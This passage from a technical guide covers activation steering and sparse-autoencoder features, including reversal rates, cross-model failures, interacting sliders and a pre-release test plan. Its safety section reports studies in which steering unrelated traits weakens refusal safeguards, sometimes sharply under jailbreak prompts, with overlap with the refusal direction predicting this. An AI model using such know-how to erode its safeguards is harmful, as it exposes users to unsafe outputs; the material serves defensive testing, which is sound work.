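Labeling an SAE feature also assumes that the feature reflects how the model works. If it does, training the dictionary again from a different random starting point should produce much the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on Llama 3 8B with dictionaries of 131,000 features and found that only 30% of the features appeared in both dictionaries.

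To compare two dictionaries, researchers often use a program to pair up their features, then count a pair as the same feature if the cosine similarity of their directions is above 0.7, as in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026). The share of features that match depends strongly on dictionary size. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports matches for 92% of features in a dictionary of 512, but only 55% in one of 32,768.

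*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial defence, finding that the features that reappear across runs carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The features that don't reappear mostly respond to rare surface details and have little effect individually. They may still reflect something real, because two runs can find the same plane but describe it with different axes, just as (1, 0) and (0, 1) cover the same plane as (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71).

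For someone choosing a slider, a frequent feature that turns up in several dictionaries is a reasonable candidate, while a rare one from a single dictionary may be an arbitrary slice of a larger pattern. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting stability alongside reconstruction quality. Better training can also raise stability. *Aligned Training* (2026) made separate runs more alike by tying each feature's detecting direction to its output direction. It also warns that the archetypal SAE, another design, was stable because every run was given the same starting point. Agreement produced this way isn't evidence that the features themselves are stable.

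### Dictionaries trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing. In many settings, the resulting features got about the same automatic interpretability scores as features from trained models. These scores measure how well a description predicts when a feature is active. A feature from a random network can score well by responding to a single word, because even a random network gives each word its own pattern of activations.

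*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that the interpretable features of random networks tend to be simple, such as a feature for one token, whereas the later layers of trained models have more abstract ones. This is the main reply to the objection that random networks have interpretable features too. The reply is fair, but it means that a high average score for a dictionary doesn't support the label on any particular feature. A feature for "tactful disagreement" would be harder to dismiss as something a random network could also produce than one for the word "sorry".

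In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and restricted the sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead. In their baselines, part of the dictionary was random and changed little or not at all during training. The baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing facts, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for ordinary SAEs.

One of these baselines is less random than it sounds, because it let each direction move as long as its cosine similarity to its starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. Such a direction can have a cosine of 0.6 with something the SAE has learned, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. If effects fall off as slowly as Luo and colleagues found, a cosine of 0.6 would be enough for good control. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the scores than against the idea that SAEs learn anything.

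Korznikov and colleagues ran a test that is harder to dismiss because the right answers were known. They mixed 3,200 invented features into artificial activations, some much more common than others. Four SAE designs explained 71% of the variation, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the others almost none, so the results depend heavily on the choice of SAE.

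### When could a dictionary find the true concepts?

Mathematics can say what would have to hold for a method to recover the concepts behind the data. Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, base their answer on causal minimality, the principle that the true causal model is the simplest one that explains the observations. They treat high-level visual concepts, such as a bicycle, as the result of suitable combinations of lower-level ones, such as wheels and a frame. Their theorem says that each learned variable then corresponds to one true concept:

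Ẑᵢ = hᵢ(Z_π(i))

Here Z stands for the true concepts and Ẑ for the learned ones. The function π allows them to be in a different order, and hᵢ allows each to have a different scale, as long as the change is reversible. The theorem needs four main conditions:

- The picture contains all the information about the concepts.
- The probabilities that link one level of concepts to the next vary smoothly.
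- Lower-level concepts respond in sufficiently different ways when a higher-level one changes.
- Each lower-level concept has its own pattern of links. For instance, "wheel" qualifies if it is the only thing that "car" and "bicycle" have in common.

Smoothness is often assumed for mathematical convenience, but the other conditions are hard to meet. For example, a picture of a closed box shows little of what is inside. Kong and colleagues note that if knights and horses always appear together, a model will learn them as one concept. Training images contain many weaker associations of this kind, and many pairs of concepts probably have nearly the same links.

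The method must also use no more links than the true model has, and nobody knows that number for photographs. In practice, Kong and colleagues use SAEs that limit how many features are active at once, not the number of links between concepts. If the theorem applied fully to such SAEs, separate training runs would agree on the features apart from their order and scale, but they often don't. The theorem is more useful as a guide to what goes wrong, such as concepts that always occur together, than as a guarantee for an existing slider.

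The method gives good control. Turning up a "full face" feature in a picture of a cat changed the whole face, while turning up an "eye" feature changed only the eyes. On one set of prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4, the method reduced the share of pictures with detectable nudity to 0.25%. But Kim and Ghadiyaram did nearly as well without the sparsity rule, so good control is weak evidence that the method has found the true concept.

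### Eight experts and a slider

People can read too much into even a good test. In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) watched eight machine-learning researchers and engineers debug CLIP with a steering tool. Seven had never used steering. In one task, text written over a picture made CLIP misidentify the object. In the other, replacing a man with a woman made it predict a lower-status job. The tool listed the SAE features that contributed most to the prediction, and participants could move a slider between −1, which removed a feature, and 1, which doubled its activity.

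At first, the eight participants could only inspect the features and reasoned from which ones looked suspicious. Once they had sliders, all eight tested a cause by changing a feature and watching the prediction. Six now based their trust on what the model did rather than on how plausible an explanation sounded. This is an improvement, but everyone used the tool without sliders first, so some of the change may come from practice.

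All eight participants corrected both faults, but they did not always understand the predictions they corrected. One fixed the text problem on the fourth attempt without noticing what it was. Another turned up features for bananas and cities until the model gave the right answers, which left the model still susceptible to written text.

Another participant removed a text feature, saw the model make the correct prediction and called this "a proof for the hypothesis". The result was good evidence that the feature influenced that prediction, but it did not show that the feature responds only to text or that removing it would help with other pictures. The experiment also did not compare the removal with an equally disruptive change in a random direction.

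Only one participant understood what the slider did. Several thought it adjusted the model's weights, and one thought it was fine-tuning. Either would wrongly suggest a lasting repair. The tool may also have encouraged narrow testing. It ranked features by their contribution to the wrong answer, and seven of the eight participants mainly tried removing those features.

Most participants were more careful than these examples suggest. Five pointed out limits to their causal claims without being asked, and one proposed a score for how each fix affects the model's other predictions. But the tasks were easy, with visible causes and a 100% success rate. With subtler faults, people would have fewer clues that a convenient fix was misleading.

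### What each kind of evidence supports

A developer who only wants a reliable slider can stop testing once the label predicts what the slider does. Claims about how the model works need more evidence, and no single result in the table is enough to identify the concept the model itself uses.

| Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|
| The feature predicts the concept on new data | The activations contain information about the concept |
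| Moving the feature changes the concept | Later layers respond to this direction at the tested strengths |
| The effect is larger than that of equally disruptive random directions | The effect depends on the direction, though nearby directions may work almost as well |
| The label correctly predicts what will change and what will not | The label describes the control well in the tested situations |
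| The effect remains when later units must stay within their normal range | The control probably doesn't rely on units behaving abnormally, though unusual combinations remain possible |
| Similar features appear in independent training runs | The feature is not an accident of one run |
| An SAE recovers known features from artificial data | The training method can find true features when the data resemble that test |

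## Testing a control on new inputs and for unwanted effects

A control can work on average and still fail for many users. Suppose a developer turns up a formality slider on ten drafts. Six become more formal by 3 points each, and four become more casual by 1.5 points each. The average gain is 1.2 points, even though the slider had the opposite of its intended effect on 40% of the drafts.

### Inputs on which a control works backwards

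Early work on steering mostly reported averages. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, looked at individual inputs. They applied CAA to 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about one behaviour each, in two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B. For each question they measured

m = logit(y₊) − logit(y₋)

where y₊ is the answer that shows the behaviour, y₋ is the other answer, and a logit is the model's raw score for a token before softmax. They steered at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope of the line is the steerability. If it is negative, turning the control up makes the behaviour less likely.

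Every behaviour had a wide range of slopes, including negative ones. For several behaviours, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the questions. Sometimes the questions formed two clusters, one where steering worked as intended and one where it had the opposite effect, so the average slope described neither cluster.

The answer format caused part of the variation in how well steering worked. The researchers had balanced the answer letters, but steering still worked better for one letter than the other. The favoured letter depended on the behaviour, and was B for corrigibility and A for a set of questions about self-awareness. In many sets, most of the variation remained unexplained after they accounted for this.

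*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) found similar results for 36 behaviours in the Llama model. Steering moved the model's answers the wrong way on about a third of all test questions, ranging from 3% for the best behaviour to 50% for the worst. A vector with no consistent effect would be expected to give a rate of 50%.

These rates count any reversal as a failure, however small, so a user would not notice some of the failures. Successes can also go unnoticed. If steering moves m from −5 to −3, it counts as a success, but the model still scores the other answer higher.

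Tan and colleagues also changed the prompts, adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Behaviours that were easy to steer with the original prompts were usually easy to steer with the new ones (a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen). Vectors transferred somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a problem because people often want to use steering to produce behaviour that the model would not otherwise show.

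### Variation across models

The same behaviours tended to be steerable in both of Tan and colleagues' models, with a rank correlation of 0.77, but *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that a control that works in one model will work in another. It tests three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. None of the three is CAA, so the results are only indirect evidence about CAA.

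DoLa is a method for making answers more factual by comparing the token probabilities at the last layer with those at an earlier one. Its developers had reported results only for the first Llama family. Da Silva and colleagues ran it on ten models and measured accuracy on TruthfulQA questions with one correct answer. Accuracy rose for two models, stayed the same for five and fell for three.

The other two methods, function vectors and task vectors, are meant to replace worked examples in a prompt. For instance, five country-capital pairs show a model that it should name the capital of a sixth country. Both methods extract a vector from the model's activations on such prompts and insert it when the prompt has no examples. The table gives the share of model-task combinations in which the vector recovered a given fraction of the accuracy that five examples would produce.

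| Method | At least half | At least 90% | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, tuned settings | 76% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 35% | 16% |

These figures are optimistic because they use the best layer for each combination. Tuning helped a lot, but about a quarter of the combinations still reached less than half the accuracy.

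Da Silva and colleagues found no architectural difference that explained the pattern. Models with post-training, which turns a raw language model into an assistant, responded better to function vectors on average but worse to task vectors. Updating a model could therefore strengthen one control and weaken another.

### Predicting success from the examples

Why are some behaviours easier to steer than others? Braun looked for the answer in the activations from which software computes the vector. If every pair of examples differs in roughly the same direction, the average difference represents them all. If the pairs differ in scattered directions, the average may represent none of them. Braun measured agreement as

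agreement = (1/n) Σ cos(Δᵢ, v)

where Δᵢ is the activation difference for pair i, v is the mean difference, and cos is cosine similarity. A second score, separation, measures how far apart the positive and negative examples lie along the steering direction:

d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √(½(var₊ + var₋))

The means and variances are those of the examples' positions along v. A high d′ means the two groups barely overlap. Across the 36 behaviours, both scores correlated significantly with the size of the steering effect and with the share of questions on which steering had the opposite of the intended effect.

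Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to six newer models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and 38 sets of questions. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖v‖² / (total variance of positives + total variance of negatives)

It resembles d′ but counts the spread of the examples in every direction, not only along v. They also tried manifold capacity, which measures how easily the two groups can be told apart after a random projection to fewer dimensions, and intrinsic dimension, the number of dimensions that the pair differences occupy. The table gives correlations with steerability.

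| Predictor | Range across six models | After removing differences between datasets | After removing differences between layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Agreement | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

The last two columns are relevant to building a slider. The ratio may help with choosing a layer, since most of the variation left after removing differences between datasets is between layers and models. The ratio also helps distinguish promising behaviours from unpromising ones, even after differences between layers are removed.

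Across all models combined, the correlation was 0.76, so the ratio accounts for about 58% of the variation in steerability. That is good for such a simple score, but it leaves about 42% unexplained. Bhattarai and Alhanai also predict the average effect on a set of questions, which can be good even when the effect reverses on many of them. Braun's results cover the failure rate, but only in one older model, and neither score identifies which inputs will fail.

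Bhattarai and Alhanai used artificial activations to study why the ratio works. They planted a known direction among many distracting ones and computed a steering vector in the usual way. The ratio closely tracked how well the vector matched the planted direction (rank correlation 0.91). This supports the idea that steering fails when the examples do not reveal the right direction, although the test assumes that a single right direction exists. All of this evidence comes from CAA and multiple-choice questions.

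### Checking a few pairs by hand

A developer can compute these scores before generating any steered text. The three pairs used earlier to explain CAA had differences of (2, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 0), with a mean of (1.67, 0.67). Their cosine similarities to this mean are 0.93, 0.75 and 0.93, so the agreement is their average, 0.87.

Now suppose the differences were (2, 0), (−1, 2) and (0, −1). Their mean is (0.33, 0.33), and their cosine similarities to it are 0.71, 0.32 and −0.71. The agreement, which is the average of these similarities, is only 0.11, and steering along the mean would move the third pair the wrong way.

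To measure separation, the developer projects each example onto the steering direction. In the first set, the positive examples lie at 3.2, 2.6 and 3.7 and the negative ones at 1.3, 0.9 and 1.9. Dividing the 1.8 gap between the means by the typical spread of 0.51 gives a d′ of about 3.5. Every positive example lies above every negative one.

With few pairs, agreement looks better than it is, because the software compares each difference with a mean that includes it. If n differences have equal length and are mutually perpendicular, they have nothing in common, but each still has a similarity of 1/√n to their mean. That is 0.58 for three pairs, 0.2 for 25 and 0.1 for 100. Comparing the differences with each other avoids this problem. Their average similarity is 0.63 in the first set and −0.45 in the second.

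Braun and colleagues found that vectors made from 5 to 30 randomly chosen pairs varied widely. In Braun's later analysis, for most behaviours, a vector made from 100 pairs had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with one made from 500 pairs, and 150 pairs were enough to reach 0.95. A developer can therefore spot an obviously incoherent set of examples with ten or twenty pairs, but should compute the scores again on a hundred or more. Because a correlation doesn't give a passing score, the scores are most useful for comparing candidate behaviours, sets of examples or layers.

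### Several controls at once

Two sliders interfere when their directions overlap. Suppose the formality direction is (1, 0) and the warmth direction is (−0.6, 0.8), both of length one. Their cosine similarity is −0.6, perhaps because the warm examples were also chatty. If the user sets both sliders to 2, the software adds

2 × (1, 0) + 2 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, 1.6)

The activation moves by only 0.8 along each of the formality and warmth directions because each slider cancels more than half of the other's movement.

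An obvious repair is to make the directions orthogonal, or perpendicular, by subtracting the overlap:

v₂′ = v₂ − (v₂ · v₁) v₁

For warmth this gives (0, 0.8), or (0, 1) after rescaling. The warmth slider no longer changes formality, but the formality slider still moves the activation backwards along the original warmth direction. To move by 2 along both original directions, the software would have to add (2, 4), which is 2.5 times as large as the first push. Larger pushes do more damage to the text.

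Perpendicular directions can still interfere in the output, because later layers combine them in ways that simple geometry does not capture, as Raj's results on vector similarity suggest. Each direction also adds to the total steering strength.

There is much less evidence on combinations of controls than on single controls. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which steering worked less well when it targeted several behaviours at once. A dynamic method that applies each control only where it is needed might help, because fewer controls would be active at once. Tests of one such method, described below, found fewer side effects, but they covered only single controls. It is too early to promise users that they can move any number of sliders freely.

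### Side effects on safety

Some unwanted effects would never appear in a test of writing quality. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, measured how steering one safety-related behaviour changes others. They applied five methods to three main models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and used 18 datasets covering refusal, bias, hallucination, social behaviour, reasoning, honesty, and moral and political judgement. The steering targets were fewer hallucinations, less bias and, as a test of robustness, less refusal. Their score for side effects is

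entanglement = √( (1/n) Σ (steered score − unsteered score)² )

over the n datasets outside the target. Squaring stops gains and losses from cancelling and gives large changes more weight. If three scores move by 1 point and a fourth falls by 20, the entanglement is about 10 points. The formula counts improvements as side effects too, which makes sense for a control that should leave those behaviours alone.

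The side effects were largest in social behaviours, such as sycophancy, and in moral and political judgement. Average entanglement for these groups was above 10% in Llama-3.1-8B and about 5% in the other two models. Reasoning changed by no more than 2% in every case, and there was also little change in a separate test with long documents. A developer who tested only reasoning would therefore have missed nearly all the side effects. However, the main reasoning tests were multiple-choice, and in Raj's study steering did much more harm to written-out mathematics.

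The direction of a side effect could also depend on the model. When Siu and colleagues steered models away from contradicting a supplied text, Gemma's political answers shifted left and Llama's shifted right. Reducing one form of bias sometimes increased another.

Limiting the steering strength reduced entanglement. By default, the researchers rejected any setting that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions by more than a fixed amount. Without this filter, steering often had a stronger effect on refusal and hallucination, but entanglement often more than doubled. They also tried conditional steering, which compares the prompt's activations with a stored pattern and steers only if they match closely enough. This was usually the most effective setting for hallucination and added only minor side effects. It did worse for bias because the prompts resembled the ordinary instructions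 used to set the gate, so steering switched on when it shouldn't have.

A harmless-looking control can also weaken a model's safeguards. Steering Llama away from contradicting a supplied text made it more likely to comply with harmful requests, even with the gate. To study this problem, Li and colleagues built CAA vectors for traits with no explicit connection to refusal, applied them to six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and measured how often the models gave unsafe answers to 100 harmful requests.

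With the plain requests, steering usually changed the rate of unsafe answers by less than 15 percentage points, but in one model, steering a single trait raised it from 4% to 42%. Changes were larger when the requests included simple jailbreak prompts, with steering raising the rate by up to 57 points or lowering it by up to 50, depending on the trait and the model. Whether the rate would rise or fall was hard to predict from the trait's name.

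The vector's overlap with the model's refusal direction was a better predictor of its effect on safeguards. Under one type of jailbreak prompt, this overlap accounted for 85–91% of the variation between traits in five of the six models, but almost none in the smallest. Removing the overlapping part, with the same subtraction as in the formality example, consistently reduced the effect on safeguards, which is good evidence that the overlap was a cause. This protection is only partial, because a model may represent refusal in more than one direction. The subtraction may also remove something that the control needs.

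Steering can also cause misbehaviour on subjects far from its source, as Cao and colleagues' insecure-code vector did. A developer therefore can't limit safety tests to topics that seem related to the control's label.

### A test plan before release

The plan below is for a control that already works in development. Every test in it needs new prompts.

| Test | What to do | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|
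| Results for each input | Compare outputs with the control off, low and high on several hundred prompts, and read the worst cases | Direct, mainly for multiple-choice questions (Tan and colleagues; Braun and colleagues) |
| Failure rate | Count prompts with no visible change separately from those where the control works backwards | Direct for reversals in multiple-choice questions; thin for open-ended text |
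| Other languages and topics | Repeat the test in every supported language and for the main kinds of request, and score relevance as well as the target | Direct for languages (SteerScope) and for changed instructions (Tan and colleagues); thin for topics |
| Long conversations | Hold conversations of 20 or more turns, move the slider partway through, then return it to zero | Indirect: most tests of steering use short answers |
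| Combinations | Test pairs of sliders at their ends, then all of them together | Thin |
| Safety | Compare harmful and harmless requests with and without the control, at both ends of the slider | Direct (Siu and colleagues; Li and colleagues) |
| Model update | Rebuild the vector, choose the settings again and repeat every test | Indirect: methods vary between models and after post-training (Da Silva and colleagues) |

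The developer should set the acceptable failure rate before seeing the results. The number of prompts to test depends on that rate. If a control fails on 30 of 100 prompts, the true rate is probably between about 21% and 39%. If it fails on none of 300, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, if a million users each tried the control once, it would fail for about 10,000 of them.

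Drafts of open-ended text vary by chance, so a control that does nothing would seem to work backwards on about half of the prompts. Averaging the scores of several drafts at each setting makes real reversals easier to recognise. Testing a placebo slider, which has no effect on the output, shows how many apparent failures come from chance.

A control needs separate testing in long conversations because steered text becomes part of the model's input. Returning a slider to zero stops the steering, but the earlier formal or gloomy messages remain in the conversation and may keep influencing the replies. Any drift in the model's persona could add to this effect. A product could offer to regenerate the last reply without steering or to start a new conversation.

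The number of tests grows quickly when sliders are combined. Three sliders have eight combinations of end positions, but ten have 1,024. Testing each pair of the ten at its end positions takes only 180 settings, which is manageable with automatic scoring. Testing in pairs can miss problems that appear only when three or more sliders are active, which is another reason to limit their combined strength.

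Safety tests should count refusals of harmless requests as well as answers to harmful ones, since a control can increase either. They should also cover the combinations of settings that users can reach. If a setting weakens the safeguards, the developer can narrow the slider's range, remove the control's overlap with refusal and test again, or drop the control.

After a model update, the old steering vector may still run without an error message because the new model's activations often have the same number of dimensions. Software should therefore store the exact model version with each control and, when the version changes, disable the control until it passes the tests again.
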